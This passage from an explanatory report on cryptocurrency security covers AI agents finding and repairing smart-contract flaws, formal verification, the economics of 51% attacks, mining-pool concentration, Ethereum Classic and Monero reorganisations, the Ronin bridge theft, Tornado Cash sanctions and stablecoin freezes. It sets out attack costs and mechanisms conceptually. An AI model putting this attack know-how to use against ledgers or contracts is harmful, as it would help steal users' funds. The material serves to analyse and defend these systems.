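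Repair looks easier on EVMbench, where GPT-5.2 could repair 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken, according to Peng and colleagues. That would make finding the flaw the main difficulty. But the best agent in CyberChainBench repaired less than a quarter of flaws with at least as much help. CyberChainBench is probably the better guide to contracts in use, because it checks repairs against transactions that real customers made.

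Knowing how to repair the code may not help those contracts. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts in CyberChainBench, or 28%, used proxies, which allow a contract's code to be replaced. Nobody could have replaced the code of the others, so the best remaining defence was to move the money out before a thief took it.

Developers are in a better position before launch, when they can run an attacking agent on their own code and redesign the contract to fix any flaws it finds before the contract holds assets. They also pay less than the thief. One GPT-5 run cost an average of $1.22, and a developer needs runs on only one contract, while Xiao and colleagues paid for runs on 2,849 contracts to find two flaws. A single run that finds no flaw is weak evidence that the contract is safe, but a developer could afford hundreds of runs.

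The most exposed contracts are therefore old ones that hold a lot of money and nobody can change. Balancer's pools were like this. Attackers can try again on the same code with each new AI model.

### Proofs about code

Testing covers only particular inputs, so it can miss one that exposes a bug. Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that code meets its specification for every possible input. A specification is a precise statement of what the code must do. For the savings pool, it might require that nobody ever withdraws more than they deposited. The forgotten subtraction would make that impossible to prove, and the proof software would usually produce an example of the failure.

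Formal verification has worked well for small, valuable contracts. In 2020 the company Runtime Verification proved that the compiled code of Ethereum's deposit contract, which takes in validators' stakes, met its specification. Validators have since sent it tens of millions of ether, with no known theft. But the contract is short and has no withdrawal function, so it is about the easiest case among valuable contracts.

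The flaw in Balancer was harder to catch. In 2022 Certora proved that depositors' shares in a pool could never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody could create shares without adding assets. Neither property prevented a customer from paying too little for what he took out. Certora says either of two further rules would have caught the flaw: that swapping one token for another and back never makes a profit, or that no operation reduces the value of a share. Its 2022 proofs also used simplified versions of the mathematical functions, which can hide small rounding errors.

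For v3, Certora proved the swap-and-return rule, but only on a simplified pool, because the full contract was too complex for Certora's software. The developers covered the rest with tests. They had also specified which way every calculation should round, which may have protected v3 as much as the proof did.

Even a complete specification can depend on facts from outside the contract. A contract that lends dollars against tokens, up to 80% of their value, cannot look up a market price itself. It relies on a price feed, which may be another contract or a service that reports prices to the ledger. A proof can show that the contract never lends more than 80% of the value the feed gives. But if an attacker makes the feed report $10 for a token worth $1, the contract will lend $8 against it while still meeting its specification, and the lenders will lose $7 when the borrower does not repay.

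Huang and colleagues traced 23% of the 541 thefts they studied to contracts that relied on a price an attacker could briefly distort. Developers can make distortion more expensive by averaging prices over time or comparing several sources. But an average lags behind the market in a real crash, so a contract may lend too much against tokens that have already lost their value.

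## Miners and validators: how few parties can block or undo a transfer

Even an owner with a safe key and a flawless contract needs a miner or validator to put her transfer in a block. Three mining pools produce more than half of Bitcoin's blocks. Acting together, they could keep her payment off the ledger for as long as they cooperated, or undo it after it had gone through, but they could not spend her coins.

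### What a majority can do

Miners who leave a payment out of their own blocks delay it but don't stop other miners from including it. Suppose miners with 58% of the computing power ignore Alice's payment but still build on blocks that include it. The other 42% still find blocks, so she waits about 24 minutes on average instead of ten. To shut her out completely, the majority must also refuse to build on any block that contains her payment. Their chain then outgrows the one that includes it, and nodes follow the chain with the most work. The remaining miners would soon notice that they lose their reward when they include her payment.

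An attacker with less than half of the power can still undo a recent payment if he is lucky. The full formula behind the odds that Nakamoto calculated, for an attacker with share *q*, honest miners with share *p* = 1 − *q* and a recipient who waits for *z* blocks, is:

P = 1 − Σ (from *k* = 0 to *z*) of [λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!] · [1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z*−*k*)], where λ = *zq*/*p*

Here λ is the expected number of blocks the attacker has found in secret by then, and *k* is the actual number. With 30% of the mining power, his chance of undoing the transfer falls from 17.7% after five blocks to 4.2% after ten.

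Both figures are slightly too low because Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. When they take longer, the attacker has more time to mine. Accounting for this raises the figures to 19.8% and 6.5%.

### Thresholds for validators

Ethereum's validators vote on the record instead of racing to extend it. A block becomes final once validators with at least two-thirds of the stake have backed it in two successive rounds of voting, which normally takes about 13 minutes. The software will not replace a final block.

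Validators with more than a third of the stake can stop finality by not voting. New blocks still record payments, but none of them becomes final. After about 26 minutes, the protocol starts to shrink the stakes of the validators that aren't voting. It continues until those still voting hold two-thirds of the remaining stake, which can take weeks.

Validators with two-thirds of the stake can finalise any valid record, including one that leaves out Alice's transfer. To cheat a merchant, though, an attacker usually needs two final records, one with his payment and one without it. Each record needs two-thirds of the votes, so the two groups of signers must overlap by at least a third of the stake. The contradictory signatures identify the validators who signed both, and the protocol can then destroy their stakes. The penalty grows with the number of offenders, and offenders who together hold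 a third of the stake lose all of it.

| Share controlled | Bitcoin (computing power) | Ethereum (stake) |
|---|---|---|
| More than one-third | Can profit by withholding blocks | Can stop finality |
| More than half | Can exclude payments and undo recent ones | Can usually choose which blocks others build on, and so exclude payments |
| Two-thirds | Nothing further | Can finalise a chosen record |
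| Any share | Cannot sign for another owner | Cannot sign for another owner |

Automatic penalties work only against offences that leave proof. A validator who omits a payment from a block has signed nothing contradictory, and the protocol can't detect whether the omission was deliberate or the payment arrived late.

### Budish's limit

A thief will compare the cost of an attack with the expected proceeds. Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, used that comparison to derive a limit on how much value a ledger can protect. The core argument of *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2025) has three steps.

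*A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, explains that a miner who runs *n* of the network's *N* units of computing power can expect *n*/*N* of the reward for each block. Because anyone can become a miner, newcomers keep joining until the miners' total spending per block is about equal to the reward, *R*. An attacker who matches the honest miners for *t* blocks must then spend about *tR*. If a successful attack brings in *V*, the reward for each block must exceed *V*/*t* to make the attack unprofitable.

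The network must pay miners *R* every ten minutes, indefinitely, to deter a thief who needs to steal *V* only once. If the amount worth stealing doubles, the payments to miners must double too. A bank vault or a police force, by contrast, can protect twice the value without costing twice as much.

Bitcoin miners' revenue fell to $19.04 a day for each petahash per second of computing power (a million billion guesses a second) on 6 December 2026 (Belov, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*). The network had about 1.04 million petahashes per second in late November (BTC Mining Markets, 2026, *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760*). All the miners together therefore earned about $20 million a day, or $137,000 a block.

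Suppose an attacker wants to pay someone $1 billion in bitcoin, wait six blocks for the goods and then take the payment back. On Budish's condition, the reward would have to be about $167 million a block to deter him, some 1,200 times its actual level. Alternatively, the seller could wait about 51 days, by which time the attack would cost $1 billion. Both the reward and the wait would actually have to be greater, because the attacker collects the rewards for the blocks in his own chain.

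Miners' income may shrink further. New coins make up almost all of it, and fees added only 0.61% in the second half of November, according to BTC Mining Markets. The number of new coins per block halves about every four years, next in 2028, so the security budget will halve then too unless the price or fees rise.

### The attacker's own machines

Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack on Bitcoin. Budish (2019) offers an explanation in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, a set of slides from a talk. Mining machines have no other use, and an attacker can't rent a million petahashes for an hour. He has to buy the machines, which will be worth only their scrap value if the attack ruins bitcoin.

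That loss can be estimated. One of the efficient machines that Belov describes makes 270 trillion guesses a second and draws 3,645 watts. Matching the network would take about 3.8 million of them and 14 gigawatts, the output of about 14 large nuclear reactors. At an assumed price of $2,700 each, the machines would cost over $10 billion, more than the proceeds of almost any theft. Schwab Asset Management's *Valuing Crypto Through the Lens of a 51% Attack* similarly concludes that the total cost may exceed what an attacker could extract.

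This deterrent depends on how much the attack would lower bitcoin's price. The attacker would lose $10 billion if his machines became worthless, but only $1 billion if they lost a tenth of their value. Some attackers would welcome a collapse. A speculator could bet against bitcoin beforehand, and a hostile state might regard $10 billion as a reasonable price for destroying it. Running costs would not stop a rich government either, since $20 million a day is about $7 billion a year, or a thousandth of US government spending.

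Falling prices also weaken the deterrent. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, an older machine in Belov's comparison loses about a dollar a day on electricity alone. Its owner has reason to switch it off or sell it cheaply, and an attacker does not need the machine to be profitable.

Proof of stake offers a more precise penalty. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that a proof-of-stake protocol can impose heavy losses on attackers without harming honest participants, if the attacker has less than two-thirds of the stake and messages reliably arrive within a known time. It also proves that this is impossible for the usual systems in which the longest chain wins, if the attacker has at least half the resources. About 36 million ether were staked at the start of 2026, so an attacker who signed two conflicting final records on Ethereum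 would lose at least 12 million ether, or $12 billion for every $1,000 in the price of ether.

### Three pools, or perhaps two

In the month to mid-June 2026, Foundry mined 27.1% of bitcoin blocks, AntPool 19.0% and F2Pool 11.9%, according to *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* by D-Central, which repairs mining machines. D-Central identified 23 pools, but these three mined 58% of the blocks. Foundry is American. AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the Chinese company that dominates the manufacture of mining machines, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*.

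The pool labels on blocks may understate how concentrated mining is. Pools send their miners a template, which fixes the transactions in the block they are working on. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), the pseudonymous developer b10c compared these templates and found that several smaller pools were sending nearly the same ones as AntPool. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports similarity scores of 99% for Poolin and 98% for BTC.com.

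This is probably because the smaller pools relay AntPool's work under their own names. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) lists the suspected relays and estimates that AntPool and its "friends" had about 40% of the computing power in early 2024. A pool of that size has an even chance of outpacing everyone else over six blocks. In D-Central's figures, the pools on b10c's list add 11.5 percentage points to AntPool's share, bringing it to 30.5%. If they all still relay its work, AntPool and Foundry alone decide the contents of more than half the blocks.

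That may overstate it, because the list dates from April 2025 and one of the pools on it now looks more independent. *Bitcoin Core versions run by mining pools* (2025), last updated in September 2026, lists when each pool first mined a type of transaction that newer versions of Bitcoin Core allow. AntPool did so in June 2025, but Braiins, a suspected relay, did so only in July 2026. A pool that merely copied AntPool should have followed it sooner, although the dates for small pools are unreliable because those pools find few blocks.

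### Pools do not own the machines

A pool's share measures how many miners have chosen to work for it. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* describes pools as collections of thousands of independent miners, and each miner can switch to another pool within minutes. In June 2014 the pool GHash.IO briefly passed half of Bitcoin's computing power. Miners left, and the operator promised to stay below 40%.

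This makes a long attack by a pool difficult, because the miners would lose income and could leave. A short attack is easier, because a pool with most of the mining power can undo six blocks in little more than an hour, before many miners would notice. The operator would also avoid most of the loss that Budish's explanation relies on, because other people own the machines that would lose their value. The freedom to leave also protects users only if miners exercise it, and Protos reports that many of them rarely, if ever, switch away from templates led by Bitmain.

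Miners can also stay in their pool but choose the transactions themselves. According to D-Central's *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026*, two existing systems, Stratum V2 and DATUM, let them do this. OCEAN, the pool behind DATUM, mined 2.9% of blocks in June.

Outsiders can watch for some kinds of misbehaviour by reading the instructions a pool sends its miners, which show which block they are building on. But outsiders have trouble watching Foundry, the largest pool. After an incident in March 2026, the operator of a public site that collects these instructions said he had never managed to get a working account there.

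On 23 March, AntPool and ViaBTC had each added a block when Foundry produced a longer chain that displaced both. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) suggests that Bitcoin has a two-block reorganisation like this roughly every three years. Foundry had found seven blocks in a row, which a pool with 27% of the mining power should do about four times a year.

One participant accused Foundry of selfish mining, in which a miner hides new blocks so that rivals waste effort on a chain that is about to lose. Most monitoring nodes received no announcement of Foundry's first block until ViaBTC's had appeared, nearly two minutes later. But one monitor received an announcement three seconds after AntPool's competing block, and a pool trying to hide its block would not have announced it. Nodes generally do not relay a block that arrives second in a tie, which would explain why so few others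 received it. The innocent explanation is more likely, and the newsletter wublock reports that researchers saw no attack. Outsiders could have settled the matter quickly if they could have seen Foundry's instructions to its miners.

### Ethereum's operators, software and hosts

Lido, the largest staking service on Ethereum, had about a quarter of the stake around the start of 2026. It spreads its customers' ether among dozens of separate operators, so, as with a mining pool, no single party controls its whole share. The largest single operator was probably Coinbase, which reported in March 2025 that it ran 11.4% of the stake. Lido's operators and Coinbase together would have had roughly the third of the stake needed to stop finality.

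Independent validators can still fail together if they run the same program. On 4 December 2025, a bug in Prysm, one of several programs that Ethereum validators use, cut the share of stake voting to about 75%. If another 9% had stopped voting, Ethereum would have lost finality. It had lost finality twice in May 2023, for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour, when bugs in two of these programs overwhelmed many validators, though payments continued on both days.

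Hosting companies are another shared weakness. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner, whose terms did not allow running validators, cut off the Solana validators that rented its servers, which held over 20% of the network's stake. Solana kept running because that was less than a third, but one company's decision had taken offline most of the stake the network could lose without halting.

Nearly all of Bitcoin's large pools use versions of Bitcoin Core, so a serious bug could affect most of them. The pools upgrade at different times, so neither a flaw in a new version nor a repair would reach all of them at once. MARA Pool was using version 29 two weeks after its release in April 2025, while Foundry took about 13 months to adopt it.

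### Ethereum Classic, 2020

Small networks have suffered the attacks that Budish's argument predicts. Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016, used almost the same mining method as that much larger network. The attackers could therefore rent plenty of suitable machines and had none of their own to lose.

Attackers replaced blocks in the ledger three times in the summer of 2020. The first attack began on 31 July and replaced 3,693 blocks, about half a day of the ledger. The data company Bitquery calculated that the attackers spent about $200,000 on rented computing power and took back $5.6 million that they had already paid, mostly to the exchange OKEx. They replaced more than 4,000 blocks a few days later, and someone replaced over 7,000 at the end of August.

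Exchanges responded by requiring far more blocks before they accepted a deposit, and the network's developers added a rule that made nodes resist long replacement chains. Ethereum Classic continued to operate, and its coins kept most of their value. Three successful attacks in a month did not cause the collapse that is supposed to deter attackers.

### Did Qubic take over Monero?

Qubic, a small blockchain project, announced on 12 August 2025 that it had "reached 51% of Monero's hashrate dominance", according to The Defiant. Monero is a currency designed for private payments, and ordinary computer processors can mine it. Qubic paid miners bonuses in its own token to mine Monero through its pool.

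Lee and Kim (2025) tested the claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks do not name their miners, so Lee and Kim combined records from nodes, Qubic's instructions to miners and evidence from Monero users who had monitored Qubic's network. They checked the result against keys that Qubic later published. Qubic mined 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks they observed, or 23.4%. Its share approached or passed 50% during a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a day or a week.

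Qubic's announcement may therefore have been accurate for an hour or so, but Qubic never had the lasting majority needed to shut out payments. It still did damage on 14 September, when a reorganisation replaced 18 Monero blocks and cancelled more than 100 confirmed payments. That is more than the ten blocks Monero wallets normally make recipients wait before spending.

Qubic earned less from selfish mining than it would have from honest mining. During the ten periods when it was most clearly withholding blocks, it had an estimated 28.3% of the computing power but only 25.8% of the blocks that survived. Counting the calmer stretches after each period, its earnings were 4% lower. In theory, a miner whose blocks always lose ties with competing blocks needs more than a third of the power to profit from withholding. Qubic's results fit that well, because it beat honest mining in only two of the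 ten periods, when it had about 35% and 34% of the power.

Lee and Kim suggest that Qubic may have wanted publicity, or hoped to gain by weakening confidence in Monero. Economists call an attack with the second motive a Goldfinger attack. If that was the plan, it failed, since Monero's price fell by only 1% between 1 August and 17 October, while the price of Qubic's own token fell by 43%.

### Ronin: five keys out of nine

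Some networks give validators much more power than Bitcoin or Ethereum does. Ronin, a network built for the game Axie Infinity, had a bridge that held assets on Ethereum and issued matching tokens on Ronin. Any five of the bridge's nine validators could sign a withdrawal, so a majority could take all the assets it held. A majority of Bitcoin miners cannot take an owner's coins in this way.

In March 2022 attackers took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in stablecoins, worth about $620 million together. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, and the thieves got control of all four by breaking into that one company. They got the fifth signature through a permission that another validator had given Sky Mavis in November 2021 to help with heavy traffic. Nobody had cancelled it when the arrangement ended. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw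 his money. The FBI blamed North Korea.

An attacker needed to compromise only one party, although the system was meant to require compromising five separate ones. For any list of validators or pools, the number of names matters less than how many companies, programs or employees an attacker has to reach.

### China's mining ban

A government caused the largest known loss of miners. In the spring of 2021, nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power was in China. The Chinese government announced a crackdown in May, and provincial authorities ordered mines to close over the following weeks. By early July, the network had lost about half of its computing power.

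Blocks slowed down because the difficulty of finding one changes only every 2,016 blocks. If half the mining power shuts down just after an adjustment, blocks take 20 minutes each and the next adjustment is four weeks away. But the miners left over several weeks, and the average delay never stayed that long. On 3 July the difficulty fell by 28%, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history, and blocks sped up again. Many Chinese miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and by December the network had regained all the computing power it had lost.

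Owners, including those in China, kept their coins and could still spend them. But the ban tested only whether Bitcoin could survive losing miners. In 2019, when by most estimates China had well over half of the world's mining power, its government could have ordered the mines to keep running and to build only on blocks it approved. It never tried this, and it gave up the ability to do so when it expelled the miners.

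## Sanctions: transactions left out of blocks and tokens frozen by their issuers

In August 2022 the United States put a program called Tornado Cash on its sanctions list and left block builders to work out what that meant for them. This came closer to choosing payments than China's expulsion of its miners did, because China never told the miners which payments to accept. For a time most Ethereum blocks came through companies that refused to carry Tornado Cash transactions, but the transactions still went through, typically a few seconds late.

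### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts launched in 2019, makes it hard to trace ether from one address to another. A user deposits a fixed amount, say ten ether, along with a hash of a secret number. Later she withdraws ten ether to a new address by giving a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which deposit, so if 500 people have each deposited ten ether, an observer can't tell which of the 500 is withdrawing. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the contracts that hold the deposits. After that nobody, including the developers, could shut down those contracts or stop someone from using them.

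OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to deal with the listed addresses. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the program, including $455 million from the Ronin theft. But $7 billion was close to the total that had ever passed through its pools, and Elliptic put the criminal part at about $1.5 billion.

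Sanctions usually work because a bank freezes an account, but Tornado Cash didn't rely on a bank. Its contracts kept running although its website went offline and Infura and Alchemy, two companies that connect many wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to use it. Soon after the sanctions, a prankster sent small sums from Tornado Cash to the public addresses of celebrities, who could not refuse them because receiving a transfer doesn't require a signature.

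### From a wallet to a block

Several parties handle a transaction on Ethereum. Alice's wallet sends it to a node, often one run by a company such as Infura. If that company refuses it, she can use another node or run her own. The transaction then waits in the nodes' mempools, which hold transactions that are not yet in a block.

Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator, the proposer, to add a block. Nearly all proposers get ready-made blocks from specialists called builders, according to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026). The order of trades in a block can be worth a lot of money, and builders are good at arranging them. They compete by offering to pay the proposer. Two builders assembled more than 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025.

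A relay sits between the builder and the proposer. If the proposer saw the block's contents before signing, he could copy its profitable trades, so the relay checks the promised payment, shows him only a summary, and releases the contents after he signs. A proposer with no opinion about sanctions can therefore approve a block that leaves out Alice's transaction.

The builder can leave out her transaction. The relay can reject any block that contains a transaction involving a listed address, and a proposer can choose to connect only to relays that do so. The other validators then vote on the finished block and could in principle refuse to vote for one that contains her transaction.

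Ethermine, then Ethereum's largest mining pool, dropped Tornado Cash transactions within two weeks of the sanctions. Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in September 2022, and the leading relay, run by the company Flashbots, filtered out sanctioned transactions from the start. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays declaring compliance with OFAC at first supplied more than 80% of the blocks built through relays. MEV Watch, a tracking site, put their peak share at 79% of all Ethereum blocks, on 21 November 2022. By February 2023 the figure was below half, as proposers moved to relays that did not filter. Builders then began filtering too. Toni Wahrstätter, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, estimated in late 2023 that about 72% of the blocks sold through relays came from builders that left out sanctioned transactions.

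*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* reports that every relay that promised to filter out sanctioned transactions let some through. When OFAC listed new addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots took two days to update its blacklist.

### How long filtering delays a payment

Suppose a share *f* of blocks, chosen at random, leaves out Alice's payment. She waits for one block, and with probability *f* it omits her payment and her expected remaining wait is the same as at the start. The average number of blocks she waits, *W*, therefore satisfies *W* = 1 + *fW*, which gives *W* = 1/(1 − *f*).

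| Share of blocks that filter | Average blocks until inclusion | On Ethereum | On Bitcoin | Chance of still waiting after ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.14 | 14 seconds | 11 minutes | almost none |
| 50% | 2 | 24 seconds | 20 minutes | 0.1% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 minute | 50 minutes | 11% |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes | 17 hours | 90% |

The first row roughly matches F2Pool, which in 2023 briefly left payments from sanctioned addresses out of its bitcoin blocks and stopped after the developer b10c noticed. When a pool of that size leaves out a payment, the average wait grows by little more than a minute. Even in the last row, the payment eventually arrives.

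*SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit profiteering by block producers, found that the median wait in 2022 was 8.87 seconds for ordinary transactions and 14.93 seconds for sanctioned ones. The six-second gap is about what we would expect if half the blocks left out sanctioned transactions. Blocks come 12 seconds apart, so a transaction sent at a random moment has a median wait of six seconds for the next block. If half the blocks leave out sanctioned transactions, only half of those transactions get in within 12 seconds, so their median wait rises to 12 seconds. Some would wait much longer, with one in 32 still waiting after five blocks.

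A six-second delay can hardly have mattered to users of Tornado Cash, who need to wait hours or days between deposit and withdrawal to get any privacy. Yet Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked the program on three blockchains and found a sharp and lasting fall in both volume and the variety of users after the sanctions. Fear of American law and the loss of the website probably caused most of the decline. The decline also reduced privacy for the users who stayed, because a withdrawal that could have come from any of 50 deposits is easier to trace than one that could have come from 500.

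For some transactions, a short delay does as much harm as exclusion. A bid that arrives after an auction closes is worthless, and someone selling a falling token loses money with every block the order misses. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that a bribe of €0.10 per block would keep out the median transaction if every block producer accepted any bribe larger than the transaction's fee. Keeping a bid out for the last minute of an auction would then cost €0.50. The victim can respond by raising her fee, which she pays only once, while the attacker has to outbid it in every block. Blocking a transaction with a €10 fee for 20 minutes would cost him more than €1,000.

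Producers also omit transactions for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Spiesberger and Hartenstein found that in September 2025 an average of 8.3 transactions per Ethereum block were left out although their fees should have earned them a place. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that builders on the BNB Smart Chain network routinely dropped valid transactions that reduced their profit. Producers therefore already have the means to filter more transactions if a government wanted them to.

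### What would shut a payment out

To exclude a payment completely, a majority of Ethereum's validators would have to reject any block containing it by withholding their votes. None of the filters used in 2022 went that far. A relay that rejected Tornado Cash transactions could not keep them out of blocks from other relays, and the proposers who used that relay kept building on those blocks.

If 80% of Ethereum's block producers leave Alice's payment out of their own blocks, she waits a minute, but if they also reject every block that includes it, she waits for as long as they keep doing so. The other 20% would probably start filtering too, to protect their rewards, even if no law applied to them.

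A majority could also find this kind of exclusion profitable. If validators with 60% of the stake shut out the rest, they would share all the rewards and each would earn two-thirds more. In an earlier model by Yeo and Zhang, a validator invited into such a coalition should always accept. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) adds a reason for the biggest validators to hesitate. The coalition has to bring in many small members to avoid being noticed, and a big validator left outside earns nothing. Under some conditions the big validators as a group do better by behaving honestly, and without them the small ones struggle to reach a majority. This makes exclusion for profit somewhat less likely, but it doesn't deter validators from obeying a legal order, which they do to stay out of court.

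No majority of miners or validators is known to have rejected blocks over sanctions. In August 2022, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he would rather close the company's staking business than obey regulators who told it to censor as a validator, but he never had to make that choice. A single government would also struggle to command a majority of Bitcoin's mining power while the biggest pool is American and the second biggest Chinese, though it would need to reach only a few firms.

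### The ruling on the code and the case against its author

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury, a lawsuit funded by Coinbase. They lost at first, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on 26 November 2024.

The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pool contracts, because the developers gave up control of them in 2020. The court therefore held that the contracts were not property and that OFAC had exceeded its authority. By the same reasoning, a contract whose developers kept an upgrade key might well be property, so the ruling may protect only contracts that nobody can change, even to fix a bug.

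The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* presents this as the result of the ruling, but the Treasury described it as a discretionary decision, which it might later have reversed. A Texas court prevented that in April by permanently barring the government from enforcing the designation. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use of the program only partly recovered.

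Authorities could still prosecute the developers. US agents arrested Roman Storm, one of the three founders, in August 2023. Prosecutors argued that he had knowingly run a business that laundered stolen money, and they pointed to the website and the profits as well as the pools. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* reports that on 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial in New York, the jury found him guilty of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

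Prosecutors asked for a second trial on those two charges in October 2026. The judge has set it for 26 April 2027, and Storm's motion for an acquittal is still undecided, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). He also awaits sentencing on the conviction, which carries up to five years in prison.

The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting Storm, warned that his conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. The warning is too broad, since the jury convicted him of conspiring to run a business. But the group reasonably questions what counts as part of that business, because Storm could no longer stop the code that mixed the money. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from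 such prosecutions.

### Inclusion lists

The delisting removed one reason to filter Tornado Cash transactions, but builders and relays can still filter any transactions they choose. Ethereum's developers have spent years on a remedy called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL).

*Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) outlines a protocol that randomly draws a committee of validators for each block. Each member publishes a list of transactions from the mempool that should go in the block. The builder must include every listed transaction that is valid and fits. The other validators keep the lists they received and vote only for a block that complies with them, so a builder who left out such a transaction would lose the whole block.

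The Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec*, the plan for a first test network, gives the committee 16 members, and one willing member is enough to list a transaction. If 80% of validators kept sanctioned transactions off their lists, all 16 members would do so only 2.8% of the time, so Alice's payment would get onto a list for 97 blocks in 100. Today, with 80% of builders filtering, only 20 in 100 blocks would include it. A majority of validators determined to exclude her could still vote for blocks that ignored the lists.

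Spiesberger and Hartenstein object that FOCIL committee members face no penalty for leaving a transaction off their lists, so an attacker could bribe all 16 for less than €2 per block. Under their proposed rule, a builder must publish every transaction he leaves out, and the next builder must include those transactions or lose his entire reward. This would make a long delay about ten times as expensive. Their estimate for FOCIL assumes that no validator refuses a profitable bribe. Some proposers chose unfiltered relays in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that some validators care about more than the next payment, though those relays may have paid better.

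Developers moved FOCIL out of Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next planned upgrade, to keep that upgrade small, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026). *Checkpoint 9* (2026) reports that by April 2026 they had made it the main consensus feature of the following upgrade, Hegotá. The *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* had noted that eight of the 11 teams writing Ethereum software already had prototypes.

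After the cryptographic warnings of early December, developers agreed on the 3rd to drop FOCIL from Hegotá and concentrate on post-quantum signatures, with formal approval due the following week, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026). Two of FOCIL's champions led the withdrawal, and all six teams responsible for the software that executes transactions supported it. A developer from one of those teams called FOCIL's design too complex. If builders don't want a user's transaction, the user still has, in the words of Ethereum's official page on *Hegotá*, "no way to force the issue other than waiting and hoping".

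### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

FOCIL would not help the owner of a frozen stablecoin, because validators will include her validly signed transaction in a block, but the transfer will fail there and she will still pay the network's fee. The token's contract checks a list of blocked addresses before every transfer, and the issuer can add an address to that list with its own key.

Tornado Cash, which was sanctioned, had pools for both ether, which has no issuer, and tokens that their issuers could freeze. Depositors could still withdraw ether, with a delay of seconds. Circle, the American company that issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 of USDC in the sanctioned contracts on the first day, so depositors could not withdraw it. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, did not freeze its tokens there because no authority had asked it to. It began freezing sanctioned addresses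 on its own initiative in December 2023.

Tether has since frozen far more than Circle. AMLBot, a company that screens crypto payments, counted about $3.3 billion in Tether's tokens frozen at more than 7,000 addresses between 2023 and 2025, and about $109 million in USDC at fewer than 400. Tether's larger supply and its popularity with criminals explain part of the 30-fold gap. Policy also contributes, because Tether often acts on a police request, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing.

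Issuers can help victims of theft by freezing stolen tokens quickly. In September 2020 thieves took about $280 million in many tokens from the exchange KuCoin. Tether froze more than $30 million of it within days, and several smaller issuers froze or replaced their own tokens. KuCoin later said it had recovered 84% of what it lost, through these measures and others. The stolen bitcoin and ether could not be frozen this way because they have no issuer.

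Even Tether can freeze tokens too late, because a freeze needs several signatures and the first appears on the public ledger before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot estimated in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million out of targeted addresses during this delay.

A freeze can also affect people who turn out to be entitled to their money, or at least to use it while a court decides. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered a freeze on about $57.6 million in USDC linked to Libra, a token that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had promoted shortly before its price collapsed. Buyers were suing the people behind Libra. Circle carried out the freeze, and the judge lifted it in August because the buyers had not shown that the money would otherwise be out of their reach. For almost three months, the holders could not spend the USDC even though they still had their keys.

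They could at least ask a judge. When an issuer freezes tokens at the informal request of the police, the owner may have to find out who made the request, and in which country, before she can challenge it. A mistaken freeze is easier to reverse than a theft, since the issuer only has to take the address off its list. But the owner cannot use her signature to move the tokens until the issuer or a court agrees to lift the freeze.

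## Forks, halts and freezes: when the participants change the record

Circle and Tether can freeze only the tokens they issue. Freezing ether or bitcoin, or taking them back, requires the cooperation of the people who run the network. They have cooperated several times, usually to undo a theft. On the Steem network, two factions used the same methods to take each other's coins.

### Who can change the rules

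Developers write new versions of a network's software, but they can't make anyone install them. Miners or validators choose which version to run. Exchanges choose which version's coins to accept, and under what name. If the network splits, everyone who held coins before the split owns coins on both resulting networks, and traders determine the price of each. Miners tend to follow the price, because they sell coins to pay for electricity.

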